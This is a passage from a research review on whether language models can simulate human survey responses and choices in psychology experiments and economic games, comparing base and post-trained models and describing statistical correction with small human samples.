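The SubPOP test questions are new to the model, but some cover subjects that were in its training data. For example, the training and test sets each include a Pew survey about gender and leadership. Other test surveys are less similar to the training surveys, such as one on guns, a topic that no training survey was devoted to.

The test provides even less evidence about new periods. Twelve of the fourteen Pew surveys in the test set are older than every survey in the training set, and the GSS questions come from 2022, which the training data cover. The model was therefore predicting answers from the recent past with the help of later polls. Suh and colleagues say it remains an open question whether such models can follow changes in opinion.

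In a small test, Krsteski, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data*, trained models on SubPOP and had them answer two questions from Pew surveys conducted after the training surveys. One asked people to compare their standard of living with their parents', and the other asked how well Supreme Court justices keep their politics out of their decisions. The trained models missed the average answer by 45 per cent on the first question, or about 1.4 points on a six-point scale, and by 33 per cent on the second. Without survey training, models prompted with only a description of each respondent missed by 48 and 31 per cent.

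Two questions are too few to be conclusive, and an average answer is a different measure from the distance that SubPOP training reduces. But if the large gains on the older questions carried over to later ones, some sign of them should have appeared here.

The same SubPOP-trained models did badly when asked to list what a person had eaten in the past day. They missed the average calorie intake by 181 per cent, twice the error of models without that training. They had been trained to choose lettered answers, whereas this task required a list of foods. Models trained on earlier answers to the diet survey itself missed by only 7 per cent, but reusing people's answers from the previous day was almost as accurate (7.6 per cent).

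### Centaur

The best-known model of this kind is Centaur, which Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) introduced in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B on Psych-101, a dataset of 10.7 million choices by 60,092 people in 160 laboratory experiments. Many of the experiments are gambling tasks in which people learn which machine pays best, and others test memory or planning. The researchers wrote out each person's whole session as text, marked the key presses, and computed the loss only on those. Fine-tuning added parameters equal to 0.15 per cent of the original number and took five days on one graphics processor.

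On participants left out of the training data, Centaur's average negative log-likelihood was 0.44, compared with 0.58 for Llama before the training and 0.56 for specialised psychological models. This means Centaur typically assigned a probability of 64 per cent to the choice the person made, while Llama assigned 56 per cent. Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one experiment.

Centaur also did better on experiments it had not seen. In a planning task whose story used magic carpets instead of spaceships, it scored 0.51, against 0.63 for Llama and 0.61 for the specialised model (lower is better). In a gambling task with three options, a number missing from its training data, Centaur scored 0.42, Llama 0.62 and the specialised model 0.98. The last score is a weak comparison because the researchers had fitted the specialised model to a task with two options. On logical reasoning, which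 they had deliberately kept out of the training data, Centaur scored 1.65 and Llama 1.92.

*Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by many of the same researchers, tested Centaur on new tasks from a larger collection called Psych-201. Centaur's predictions improved on the base model's by an average of 0.28 standard deviations (standard error 0.10). This is reasonable evidence that the training carries over to other laboratory tasks, although the size of the benefit is uncertain.

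The benefit is smaller outside the laboratory. Hu and colleagues tested Centaur on the 20-dataset benchmark, where a uniform guess scores 0. Centaur scored 8.54, better than the Llama base model's 1.21 but about half the 16.56 of Meta's ordinary instruction-tuned version. They attribute Centaur's improvement to its keeping the base model's spread of answers on questions that divide people.

The difference in tasks probably matters too. Centaur learned to predict a person's next choice from dozens of their earlier ones, but in the benchmark it has to answer a single question about a whole population. Psych-101 also has little information about who the participants were, and most of them came from rich Western countries. A survey researcher who wants percentages for a new question therefore has no reason to prefer Centaur to a good assistant.

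### What did Centaur learn?

Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, argue that Centaur relies on statistical cues in the data and doesn't understand the tasks. They altered the text of the four tasks on which it did best. In one version they deleted the instructions, in another they replaced them with an order to always choose the key J, and in a third they deleted everything except the sequence of key presses.

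Centaur still predicted people's choices better than the specialised models on all four tasks when it was given no instructions or the misleading instruction. It did so on two tasks when it was given only the key presses. It must therefore get some of its accuracy from patterns in the choices, such as a person's tendency to repeat or alternate them.

The misleading instruction is weaker evidence than it seems, because the transcript after it shows a participant who keeps pressing other keys, and a good predictor of that participant should ignore the instruction. Centaur also predicted best with the original text on every task, so it uses the context to some extent. Chris Burr of the Alan Turing Institute, who took part in neither study, told Live Science for its article *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* that the critique doesn't refute the wider programme but does "shift the burden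 of proof". Centaur's developers had not replied to Live Science's questions when it published the article. Their closest response is the later result on the new Psych-201 tasks, which counts against pure memorisation but doesn't show which cues Centaur uses.

Musslick (2025) raises a more serious criticism for anyone who wants simulated participants, accepting that Centaur predicts well but finding that the behaviour it generates differs systematically from human data. A model can predict people's choices well without generating realistic behaviour. For example, the rule "this person will repeat the last choice" may predict real people's next key press quite accurately, because each prediction uses the key the person actually pressed last. A simulated participant who followed that rule would press the same key for the entire experiment.

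Binz and colleagues had checked for this by feeding Centaur's own choices back to it in three tasks. In one gambling task it earned 54.1 points on average, and people earned 52.8. In a planning task it reproduced the human mix of people who plan ahead and people who repeat whatever paid off last time. However, both kinds of task were in its training data, so these checks don't show whether Centaur can generate realistic behaviour in an unfamiliar task, as it would need to for somebody trying out a new experiment on simulated participants.

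Other critics object to the claim that Centaur is a step towards a unified theory of the mind. Pirolli (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, calls Centaur a step towards a model of behaviour without cognition, and notes that the developers toned down their original claim before publication. The objection matters for psychology but much less for simulation, since a pollster doesn't need to know why a forecast is right.

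### Models built to make decisions

Training on human choices can also improve a model's scores without teaching it much about the situation. *Training Large Language Models on Human Strategic Behavior* (2026), a Princeton senior thesis, covers more than 2,400 games in which two players each choose between two actions. Four models trained on the human choices became better at predicting them. But when the models played the games themselves, the training had only made them less confident, whatever the payoffs. Adjusting a single temperature setting can have much the same effect, as it did for GPT-4's survey answers.

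A newer class of models, called decision models, produces less confident answers by design. They take a description of a situation and a list of options, and return a probability for each option without writing any text. *Decision Models as Scalable Economic Surrogates that Capture Human Variation* (Saxena, Caccioli and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) compared ten of them with eight language models. Developers train decision models to make decisions in general, such as which customer request to handle first, and not to imitate people. Saxena and colleagues suggest training them on human choices as a next step.

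In a survey about how households would react to a 10 per cent change in earnings, the four leading decision models came closer to the distribution of human answers than any language model did. Most of the language models had a divergence of 1.22 to 2.47, which was worse than the 0.66 for a uniform guess. In economic games such as the Ultimatum Game, the leading decision models again matched the spread of human choices better, but the language models were better at picking common choices.

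In the third test, applicants for a real call-centre job had chosen between a standard office job and a more flexible one at various wages. As the wage gap changed, the applicants' choices shifted gradually, as did those of the decision models, but the language models switched abruptly from one job to the other. About a quarter of the applicants had apparently chosen at random, though, and the researchers removed this inattention from the data before comparing. Nearly all the models chose at random far less often than people did.

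Part of the decision models' advantage may come from the method. The decision models reported probabilities, while the language models gave single answers, which makes assistants look too unanimous. Asking the assistants for percentages would have been a fairer test. The human data were also public before the models were trained. For a simulation with many thousands of agents, speed may be the stronger argument for decision models, since the leading ones were roughly ten times faster than the fastest language model.

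### Correcting the model with a small human sample

None of these models is reliable enough to use on a new question without checking. Statisticians can use an unreliable model safely if some real people also answer the question. Krsteski and colleagues tested one method for doing this, called prediction-powered inference.

Suppose a researcher has demographic details for 10,000 people and money to interview 100 others from the same population. A language model predicts that 62 per cent of the 10,000 would say yes to a question. It predicts 60 per cent for the 100, but only 48 per cent of them say yes. The model's prediction is 12 points too high for the people interviewed, so the researcher subtracts 12 from 62 to get an estimate of 50 per cent.

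The model's general tendency to say yes has cancelled out. What remains is its information that the 100 interviewees were slightly less inclined to say yes than the 10,000, so the interviews alone, at 48 per cent, were probably a little low. If the model is bad at telling people apart, this adjustment is mostly noise. The full method therefore multiplies the model's predictions by a weight λ between 0 and 1:

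$$\hat\theta_\lambda=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lambda\hat y_i+\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(y_j-\lambda\hat y_j).$$

Here ŷ is a predicted answer, y is a real one, N is the number of people with predictions only, and n is the number interviewed. With λ = 1, the estimate is 50 per cent, as above. With λ = 0.5, it is 31 + 48 − 30 = 49 per cent. With λ = 0, the model's predictions are not used and the estimate is 48 per cent.

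The best weight for the predictions depends on how well they correlate with individual people's answers. Suppose a researcher has interviewed 100 people, the correlation is 0.3, the predictions and answers have the same variance, and N is very large. Giving the predictions full weight then makes the estimate less precise than using the interviews alone, as if the researcher had interviewed only 71 people. With the best weight, which is also 0.3, the estimate is as precise as one from 100/(1 − 0.3²), or about 110, interviews alone. Matching the precision of 200 interviews would require a correlation of about 0.7.

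Krsteski and colleagues' results fit this arithmetic. They tried four ways of simulating answers to the diet survey and the two Pew questions, each time with 100 real respondents. The average errors ranged from 35 to 86 per cent without correction, and fell to between 3 and 5 per cent with correction and a well-chosen weight. Giving the model's answers full weight made the estimates less precise than using the human answers alone. The chosen weights made them as precise as estimates from 101 to 114 real respondents.

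The corrected estimates were accurate mainly because they relied on the human answers. A random sample of 100 people has no systematic error, and the weights given to the models' answers averaged only 0.15 for diet, 0.3 for living standards and 0.05 for the Supreme Court. The correction also applies to the overall average and can increase the error for a subgroup. In the diet survey, it reduced the error for six of seven subgroups but raised it for women from 4.6 to 7.3 per cent.

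### Does needing human data defeat the purpose?

A model is of little use to somebody who wants one percentage from one new survey. They still have to interview people to find out whether the model is right, and adding the model to 100 interviews saves at most the cost of 14 more. Asking an assistant to estimate the percentage is cheaper. Bang and colleagues suggest combining such estimates with a small sample, but this assumes that the assistant errs no more on this question than on earlier ones.

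Training on old surveys is easier to justify, because the data already exist and one trained model can serve many projects. A quarter of the SubPOP data gave about three-quarters of the improvement. However, Suh and colleagues estimate that Mistral-7B would need 25 times as much data to reduce its distance to human answers from 0.096 to 0.07. That is about 80,000 questions, and Pew's panel would take more than 60 years to supply that many usable ones at its past rate. Other survey organisations could shorten the wait, but old answers would still be a poor guide to opinions that have since changed.

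A researcher who can afford a larger sample can train the model on some of the answers and use the rest for correction. The two sets must be separate, because a model looks more accurate than it really is when compared with answers it was trained on. With 1,000 human answers to the diet survey, Krsteski and colleagues got the smallest error by using 200 for training and 800 for correction.

*Beyond the Mean*, a 2026 conference paper on a survey about COVID-19 misinformation, reports instead that with a small pilot sample, training beat both prompting and statistical correction on almost every measure. Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of measures, which here include whether the simulated answers preserve the links between people's characteristics and their beliefs, and whether they match individual respondents' answers. Correcting an average doesn't change any simulated answer,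 so it can't improve either. A researcher who needs a trustworthy percentage should therefore use most of the human answers for correction, and one who needs a set of realistic individual questionnaires should use them for training.

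## Do base models predict choices in games and experiments better?

Unlike surveys, which record what people say, games record what people do when money is at stake and another player has just treated them well or badly. Games also give researchers much more data for comparing models, since one participant may make dozens of decisions. In the two largest comparisons, base models predicted people's choices better than their post-trained versions did. But their lead was small in one, and in the other, post-trained models did better on decisions without a history. Both comparisons only required the models to predict a real person's next choice, which is much easier than playing a whole game as a person would.

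### The first simulated players

The early simulations provide little evidence about base models. Aher and colleagues ran their Ultimatum Game on five models from OpenAI's "text-" series, which the company had tuned to follow instructions. The most capable model behaved much like human players, almost always accepting half the money or more and rarely accepting a tenth or less, while the smaller models accepted at the same rate whatever the offer. In the most capable model's simulations, men accepted $2 out of $10 from a woman 60 per cent of the time, and women accepted the same offer from a man only 20 per cent of the time. Some experiments with people have also found differences between men and women, but the results are inconsistent, so a gap this large may be exaggerated.

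In *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents*, Horton, Filippas and Manning (2023) had models play dictator games, in which one player alone decides how to divide the money. Models told to care about equality chose equal splits, and models told to care only about themselves kept as much as they could. Without such an instruction, some models maximised the total payout and others chose selfishly. The first draft of the paper used versions of GPT-3 that OpenAI has since withdrawn, and the current draft uses GPT-4 and dozens of newer models. In a related test, GPT-4 judged whether a shop may raise the price of snow shovels after a storm. It answered 100 times for each combination of political outlook and price, and all 100 answers were the same for about half of the combinations.

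Horton and colleagues argue that models resemble people partly because developers design them to respond as a person would, citing research on post-training. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025), which simulates laboratory experiments on business operations, makes a similar assumption. It covers only instruction-tuned models, on the grounds that training on human feedback may make their judgements more humanlike. Nobody tested this assumption on a large scale in games until 2026.

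### Ten thousand decisions in repeated games

In March 2026, Shapira and colleagues compared 120 matched pairs from 23 model families on 10,050 decisions that people had made in four kinds of game.

In the bargaining game, two players take turns proposing how to divide a sum of money that loses value each round, and they can attach messages to their offers. In the persuasion game, a seller recommends a product to a buyer in each of 20 rounds. The seller profits from every sale, even if the product is bad, so the buyer has to decide how far to trust the recommendations. In the negotiation game, a buyer and a seller exchange price offers for a single item, and either can leave and trade with someone else for no gain.

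The fourth group consists of two matrix games, in which a small table shows all the payoffs. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if they both cooperate than if they both defect. In the Battle of the Sexes, the players want to choose the same option but disagree about which is better. The data come from 195 people who played ten rounds of each game.

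For each decision, the researchers gave the model the rules and everything that had happened so far, then renormalised its probabilities for the possible decisions. They correlated its probability of "accept" (or "buy", or "cooperate") with what people did, coded as 1 or 0. The model with the higher correlation counted as the better predictor.

They applied two filters separately to each kind of game. The first removed a pair if either model, on average, put less than 80 per cent of its probability on the decision words. The second removed a pair if neither model's correlation reached 0.3.

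| Game | Human decisions | Base wins to post-trained wins, filtered | Without filters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | 1,788 | 75 to 4 | 100 to 20 |
| Persuasion | 3,180 | 32 to 4 | 87 to 33 |
| Negotiation | 1,182 | 25 to 1 | 94 to 26 |
| Repeated matrix games | 3,900 | 81 to 13 | 99 to 21 |
| All | 10,050 | 213 to 22 | 380 to 100 |

Base models beat post-trained models in 213 comparisons and lost in 22, a ratio of nearly ten to one, but this count excludes about half of the 480 comparisons, which were filtered out. Without the filters, base models win about four times as often as post-trained models. The first filter is easy to defend, but the second removes a further 99 comparisons in which neither model predicted people well, and these matter to anyone deciding whether to use such models at all.

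The prompt format also explains part of the ratio. In the main comparison, each post-trained model got the prompt in its usual chat format and each base model got plain text. Base models won 5.0 times as often as post-trained models when both got plain text, and 5.3 times as often when both got the chat format, even though the base models had not been trained to use it.

Changing the instructions made little difference. The researchers tried 14 wordings, ten of which left enough usable pairs in bargaining and negotiation. Base models predicted better in 959 of the 1,003 comparisons under those ten wordings. They won 105 to 3 when the prompt asked for a prediction of what a participant had decided, and 100 to 6 when it described a selfish player. The post-trained models' errors therefore can't be due simply to giving their own choices instead of predicting someone else's.

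### How large is the difference?

A model wins a comparison whether its correlation is higher by 0.01 or by 0.5, so the win counts don't show how much better the base models are. The correlations for individual pairs do. The table gives four examples, with the base model first. It leaves out the persuasion game, for which none of the four pairs passed the filters. (The Qwen pair also fails the second filter in bargaining and negotiation.)

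| Pair | Bargaining | Negotiation | Repeated matrix games | Lotteries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.45, −0.03 | 0.35, −0.02 | 0.41, −0.15 | 0.19, 0.67 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.42, 0.08 | 0.38, 0.04 | 0.47, 0.40 | 0.46, 0.69 |
| Olmo-3-32B | 0.44, −0.14 | 0.30, 0.04 | 0.48, 0.16 | 0.65, 0.68 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.23, −0.07 | 0.24, −0.13 | 0.51, 0.34 | 0.77, 0.74 |

The gap between base and post-trained models is large in bargaining and negotiation, where the post-trained models' predictions are almost uncorrelated with what people did. For some, the correlation is slightly negative, meaning they tend to give a higher probability of acceptance to offers that people refused. The median gap in correlation in bargaining grows from 0.22 for models below 3 billion parameters to 0.36 for those with at least 14 billion. In the matrix games it is much smaller, growing from 0.04 to 0.11.

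Even the base models are not good predictors in absolute terms. A correlation of 0.45 accounts for about a fifth of the variation in people's decisions. At least one of the two models reached 0.5 in only 4 of the 480 comparisons, all in the matrix games. Because some human choices are unpredictable, a simple rule based on the size of the offer would be a more useful benchmark than a correlation of 1. If such a rule also reached 0.45 in bargaining, the base model's use of the messages and the history would have added no predictive accuracy.

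Correlation also does not test whether the predicted rates are right. Suppose people accept 20 per cent of low offers, 50 per cent of middling ones and 80 per cent of generous ones, and a model predicts 80, 85 and 90 per cent. The predicted rates correlate perfectly with the real ones, but simulated players using this model would accept most low offers, when real players would reject four out of five. A model that predicted 25, 45 and 80 per cent would have a slightly lower correlation but be far more useful.

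The 235 comparisons are not independent, although the significance test treats them as if they were when it gives odds of less than one in 10⁴⁰ that the result is due to chance. Within each game, all the pairs are tested on the same human decisions. The Qwen family accounts for 97 of the comparisons, and several models appear in two pairs. For instance, the same CodeLlama Instruct model is compared with both a general base model and one specialised in Python. The evidence therefore amounts to much less than 235 independent experiments, but the direction of the result is still convincing because base models won most comparisons in each of the seven largest families.

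### Where post-trained models predict better

Shapira and colleagues expected the base models' advantage to depend on the history of play, so they also tested decisions that had none.

One such test used about 93,000 human decisions from 2,416 matrix games that people had played only once. The post-trained models predicted these decisions better in 57 comparisons and the base models in 14, with the post-trained models ahead in a majority of comparisons for each of the 12 types of game. Another test used 1,001 choices between two lotteries, such as a 60 per cent chance of $10 or an 80 per cent chance of $7, with a small payment otherwise. The post-trained models predicted better in 62 comparisons and the base models in 28.

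The same reversal appears within the repeated games. In the first round of bargaining, the post-trained models won 61 to 32, but from the second round on, the base models won 82 to 4. The first-round results for negotiation (39 to 33) and persuasion (30 to 23) also favour post-trained models, but differences that small could easily be due to chance.

To explain the reversal, the researchers compared the models' predictions with the Nash equilibrium of each one-shot game, a combination of strategies in which neither player can gain by changing only their own. In the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, both players defect at equilibrium. In some other games, players choose at random with particular probabilities.

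Suppose Ann prefers a concert and Ben prefers a film. Each gets 2 points if they meet at their own favourite, 1 point if they meet at the other's, and nothing if they go to different places. If Ben goes to the concert with probability q, Ann can expect 2q points from the concert and 1 − q from the film. These are equal when q is 1/3, so Ann then has no reason to change her strategy. By the same calculation, Ben has no reason to change his when Ann goes to the film with probability 1/3. In this equilibrium, each goes to their own favourite two-thirds of the time. The game has two more equilibria, one in which both always go to the concert and one in which both always go to the film. When a game had several equilibria, Shapira and colleagues used the one in which players choose at random.

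The equilibrium predicted the one-shot games fairly well, with a correlation of 0.62 between its probabilities and the share of people who chose each option. The post-trained models' predictions had an average correlation of 0.41 with the equilibrium, compared with 0.28 for the base models' predictions. Shapira and colleagues conclude that post-training makes a model's predictions "normative", meaning closer to how people should behave according to game theory than to how they do behave. This makes the predictions more accurate when people follow the theory and less accurate when they bear grudges, return favours or bluff.

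The explanation is plausible, but it combines two ideas of how people should behave. For a game theorist, a rational player defects in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, while the people who rate an assistant's replies would probably prefer it to recommend cooperation. *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026) compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B in that game. The base version cooperated with near certainty, and the instruction-tuned version moved towards defection. That shift fits the game theorist's idea, but it comes from one game and one pair of models. The base version's near-certain cooperation also doesn't match how people play, since many of them defect.

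The figures reported for the one-shot result are also inconsistent. Shapira and colleagues report correlations with human choices in these games for every pair, and all of them, for both base and post-trained models, lie between −0.13 and 0.16. The filter requires at least one model in a pair to reach 0.3, so no pair should have passed, yet the win count covers 71 pairs. Until someone reconciles these figures, the 57 to 14 result is less reliable than it looks.

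The lotteries are better evidence because many models predict them well, but the reversal does not hold for all models. Among the 32 Qwen pairs, the base model has the higher correlation in 21, the post-trained model in 8, and 3 are tied to two decimal places. The best base model, Qwen2-72B, and the best post-trained model, Yi-34B, have almost equal correlations, at 0.81 and 0.82. Much of the post-trained models' lead comes from families such as Llama and Gemma, whose base models predict lotteries poorly. Post-training may teach those models to use the stated odds and prizes, which the better Qwen base models could apparently already do.

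### Twenty-six million responses

Binz and colleagues published a much broader comparison in May 2026. Their dataset, Psych-201, contains transcripts from hundreds of psychology experiments, with 25.9 million responses from 208,021 participants. Besides economic games, it includes tests of memory and reasoning, judgements about moral dilemmas, and tasks in which people decide whether a string of letters is an English word. Each transcript covers one person's session from the instructions to the last response.

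The researchers scored base and post-trained models from the Qwen, Llama and Olmo families by their average negative log-likelihood for people's responses. Unlike correlation, this measure penalises a model for misjudging how often people give each response. They gave both kinds of model the plain transcript because the post-trained models did even worse with their usual chat format.

The base model did better in almost every direct comparison. The researchers measured the difference in each experiment using Cohen's d, the gap between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores. The base models' average advantage across experiments was 0.11 over instruction-tuned models, 0.14 over models trained to reason and 0.07 over models trained to process images.

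These effects are small. If the scores follow a bell curve and d is 0.11, a random score from the base model will be better than a random score from the post-trained model about 53 per cent of the time. But d is the average difference divided by the standard deviation, which includes how much participants vary in predictability, and that variation affects both models equally. A base model could therefore predict nearly every participant slightly better and still have a small d.

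The gap between base and instruction-tuned Qwen models has grown, from 0.02 in the second generation to 0.04 in version 2.5, 0.13 in the third generation and 0.16 in version 3.5. Over the same period, the base models got better at predicting people. This trend is the strongest reason not to assume that better assistants will be better simulated participants, though it comes from a single developer. It also depends on the researchers' method, which required the models to predict each response immediately, whereas recent post-trained models often write out their reasoning before they answer.

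To check whether overconfidence explains the gap, Binz and colleagues also measured accuracy, meaning how often the response a model rated most likely was the one the person gave. Overconfidence worsens a model's negative log-likelihood even when the model correctly identifies the most popular response, but it doesn't change accuracy. The post-trained models were less accurate too, so post-training must also have changed which response they rated most likely.

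This check rules out overconfidence as the whole explanation, but it doesn't show how much of the gap overconfidence causes. The researchers could measure this by flattening each model's probabilities with a temperature fitted on other experiments. In tests by Meister and colleagues, that correction halved GPT-4's error on survey questions but barely helped Llama 3 70B.

Economic games have one of the smaller gaps between base models and chatbots. The Decoder's *Making AI chatbots helpful weakens their ability to simulate human behavior* reports average gaps of 0.06 for economic games, 0.12 for reasoning and 0.18 for language tasks, taken from the study's chart of results by type of experiment. Binz and colleagues suggest that the gap is largest for language tasks because base models are trained purely on human language, and that training for correct reasoning removes the shortcuts and mistakes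 that people make. A psychologist simulating word judgements therefore has more to gain from using a base model than an economist simulating games.

### Do the two studies agree?

A difference of 0.06 standard deviations seems hard to square with 213 wins to 22, but the results are more compatible than they look. Psych-201 contains the same repeated matrix games that Shapira and colleagues used, and in those games the base models' typical lead was modest in both size and practical importance. It also contains the one-shot games, where the post-trained models may have been ahead. The very large gaps came from bargaining and negotiation with written messages, which come from a separate collection. (Because of the shared games, the two studies are not completely independent confirmations of each other.)

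In those bargaining and negotiation games, the human players' opponents were language models, which the website presented under ordinary names such as Alice. In the matrix games, people played against moves prepared with GPT-4 and knew that their opponent might be artificial. A post-trained model may rate another assistant's polite, well-argued offers as more acceptable than a person would. If so, its prediction errors might shrink in games between two people, who write shorter messages and make odder offers, but nobody has run that comparison.

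The studies' results on individual decisions under risk seem to conflict. Shapira and colleagues found that post-trained models were better at predicting choices between lotteries, whereas Binz and colleagues found that post-training made predictions worse in every type of experiment, including risky choice. The most likely reason is that the prompts differed. In the lottery test, each prompt contained one problem, and the model predicted what share of people would choose each option. In Psych-201, the prompt included all the earlier choices in the session by the person whose choice the model was predicting.

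This suggests a simpler explanation than a bias towards how people should behave. Pretraining teaches a base model only to continue documents, which gives it a lot of practice at predicting that a writer's repeated behaviour will continue. If a player has rejected every low offer for ten rounds, the model should assign a higher probability to another rejection. Post-training, which rewards good replies, may weaken this tendency. Without a history, there is no pattern to continue, and an assistant model's better ability to interpret the instructions matters more. GPT-3's performance on the American election survey fits this explanation, because it did well when the prompt contained eleven of the person's own answers.

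Both explanations predict that base models will do better as the history grows, so the published results can't distinguish between them. A direct test would have models predict a person's choices in the same lotteries twice, once without any history and once after seeing twenty of that person's earlier choices. If base models had an advantage only with the history, the advantage would come from using it, since the rational choice in each lottery would be the same both times.

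Neither study asked post-trained models to state what percentage of people would choose each option, the method that made them most accurate on surveys. An economist could ask a post-trained model what percentage of players will accept 30 per cent of the money. Its estimate could well be better than one based on the base model's token probabilities, particularly for a well-known game. But asking for a percentage before each move of a long game would be cumbersome, and the answer would describe players in general rather than the particular player whose move is being predicted.

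### Predicting a move and playing a game

In both studies, the model's input for each prediction included the person's actual earlier choices. If the model wrongly predicted that a player would cooperate in round three, the input for round four showed the player's actual choice. A simulated participant's errors are not corrected this way, because its own choices become part of the history and the other player reacts to them.

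Small errors in predicting each choice can build up over a repeated game. Suppose two people are cooperating in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, and each has a 95 per cent chance of continuing to cooperate in any round. The chance that neither defects in ten rounds is (0.95 × 0.95)¹⁰, or 36 per cent. A model that gives each player a 90 per cent chance is wrong by only five percentage points per decision, but when two copies of it play each other, only 12 per cent of games go ten rounds without a defection, a third of the human figure. A model could also err in the other direction and simulate players who never defect.

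*Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) showed that a model can predict choices in a task better than another model but perform the task worse. In the gambling task it used, one option pays out 80 per cent of the time and the other 20 per cent, and the two swap after 50 rounds. Centaur, which was trained on people's choices in experiments, predicted the next choice better than Llama 3.1 70B, although the choices came from a standard mathematical model of learning, not from people. When each model had to make all the choices itself, Centaur adapted only weakly to the swap, less convincingly than Llama, and in some runs it stuck with the losing option to the end.

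The same thing happened in a task with data from 31 real participants. People explore unfamiliar options more when they have six choices left than when they have only one, because they can still use what they learn. Centaur predicted these people's choices about as well as a specialised psychological model did, but its own choices did not show the effect. Namazova and colleagues' results don't show whether a base model would have done better, because their main text calls the Llama models base models and their supplement calls them Instruct versions.

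An earlier paper, *Turning large language models into cognitive models* (2023), did test a base model. Binz and Schulz found that the original LLaMA chose worse than people in two gambling experiments. They measured regret, the reward given up by not picking the best option. In one experiment, average regret was 1.24 for people and 1.85 for LLaMA. In the other, the exploration task just described, it was 2.33 for people and 7.21 for LLaMA. LLaMA also failed to explore as people do. After training on human choices, its regret fell to 1.35 and 2.38. However, LLaMA is very old by now, and the test did not compare it with an assistant made from the same model.

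Post-trained models have played many more whole games, with mixed results. Aher and colleagues simulated Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment, in which an experimenter orders participants to give another person increasingly strong electric shocks. The model wrote what the participant did at each of 30 shock levels, and each action was added to the record used for the next level. Of 100 simulated participants, 75 went on to the last shock, compared with 26 of Milgram's 40 (65 per cent). Refusals were most frequent at the level where the victim begins to protest. The results are close, but the experiment is so famous that the training text must contain many accounts of how it went. The researchers also wrote a new scenario with the same structure, to guard against the model recalling those accounts.

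Simulated players tend to be too uniform in games such as Rock, Paper, Scissors. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (2025) reports that models playing this game depart from ideal play in the same ways as people, but more strongly. After a loss, many models made the same kind of switch more than 60 per cent of the time, whereas people used a variety of rules. Models also cooperated more in a Prisoner's Dilemma described as open-ended, even when there was no chance of a second round.

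*Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (Gao and Raffo, 2026) compared how models and people played whole games. Five small open models played 100 rounds, with the choices relabelled as blue and yellow to make the game harder to recognise. People had cooperated 56.1 per cent of the time with a fixed partner and 28.5 per cent of the time with changing partners, since there is little point in building trust with somebody you won't meet again. Qwen2.5-7B cooperated in every round of both versions, and Falcon and Gemma stayed above 87 per cent in both. Unlike people, Phi cooperated less with a fixed partner (28 per cent) than with changing ones (50 per cent).

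This is a small student project, and its changing-partner game differs from the human version. People learned from experience that strangers often defect, whereas the models were only told that their opponent would change and saw no record of earlier opponents. Two copies of a cooperative model will also keep rewarding each other for cooperating. Still, a model that always cooperates is no substitute for a group of people who cooperate about half the time. Gao and Raffo did not compare base models with their post-trained versions, so we can't tell from their results whether post-training caused the excess cooperation. The Llama-3-8B result suggests that post-training need not be the cause, because that base model cooperated more than its post-trained version.

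### An experiment that could settle it

The missing experiment would have base and post-trained models play complete games, and compare their play with new games between people. It would need at least three features that existing studies lack.

The human players should play each other in an unpublished game, so that neither the opponents' messages nor the results could have come from a language model. A repeated bargaining game with unfamiliar rules and free-text messages would be a good choice, since the largest reported differences are in bargaining and negotiation. The difference between two halves of the human games could serve as a benchmark, since a perfect simulation should differ from one half about as much as the other half does.

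Both models in each matched pair should then do two tasks with the same prompts. In the first, each model predicts every human decision from the real history, as in the existing studies. In the second, two copies of each model play hundreds of games against each other, from the first offer to the last, with nothing from the human games in the prompt. Some games should also pair a model with a person, because two copies may settle into habits that a human opponent would disrupt. The researchers should beforehand fit one temperature per model on a different game, so that overconfidence alone doesn't decide the result.

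Besides the average offer, the comparison should cover how many games end without a deal, how long players take to agree, how they respond after a low offer, and how much individual players differ. A model could match the average offer and still get all of these wrong. The comparison should also include a simple learning model and a rule based on offer size as baselines, since both need almost no computing power.

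If base models did better than assistants on both tasks, economists would have good reason to use them as simulated players. If they did better only on the first, they would still be useful for filling in a missing decision or predicting a real player's next move, but a simulated game between two base models would be no more trustworthy than one between two assistants. Researchers could run the experiment with open models and a few hundred paid participants.

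## Why does instruction tuning change the answers?

Post-training makes a model's answers less varied, moves some of them to a different option and exaggerates the differences between simulated groups, but it also tends to improve the model's estimates of survey percentages. Researchers have four main explanations. Training towards preferred replies may remove variety, or it may favour answers that people approve of over answers that match what they do. A post-trained model may be answering as an assistant that is playing a person. Or post-training may simply damage the model. More than one of these explanations can be true, but they lead to different predictions and remedies.

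### Lost diversity

Pretraining gives a model an unlimited penalty for ruling out an answer that somebody gives. Preference training instead gives each reply a score, the reward, for how much people are likely to prefer it, and pushes the average reward up. A second term usually keeps the model close to its starting point. The quantity to maximise is

$$J(\pi)=\sum_x \pi(x)\,r(x)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0),$$

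where π₀(x) is the starting model's probability for answer x, π(x) is the new probability, r(x) is the reward, and β sets the strength of the pull back to the starting model. At the maximum, r(x) − β ln(π(x)/π₀(x)) has the same value for every answer, which gives

$$\pi^*(x)\propto \pi_0(x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x)}{\beta}\right).$$

Suppose a base model splits 60–40 between "yes" and "no", the reward for "yes" is higher by 1, and β is 0.5. Training then multiplies the weight of "yes" by e², or 7.39. The weights become 4.43 and 0.40, so the split is about 92–8. If the reward for "no" is higher by 1 instead, the weights are 0.60 and 2.96, and the split is about 17–83. Training can therefore make a modest majority nearly unanimous or reverse it, depending on which answer has the higher reward.

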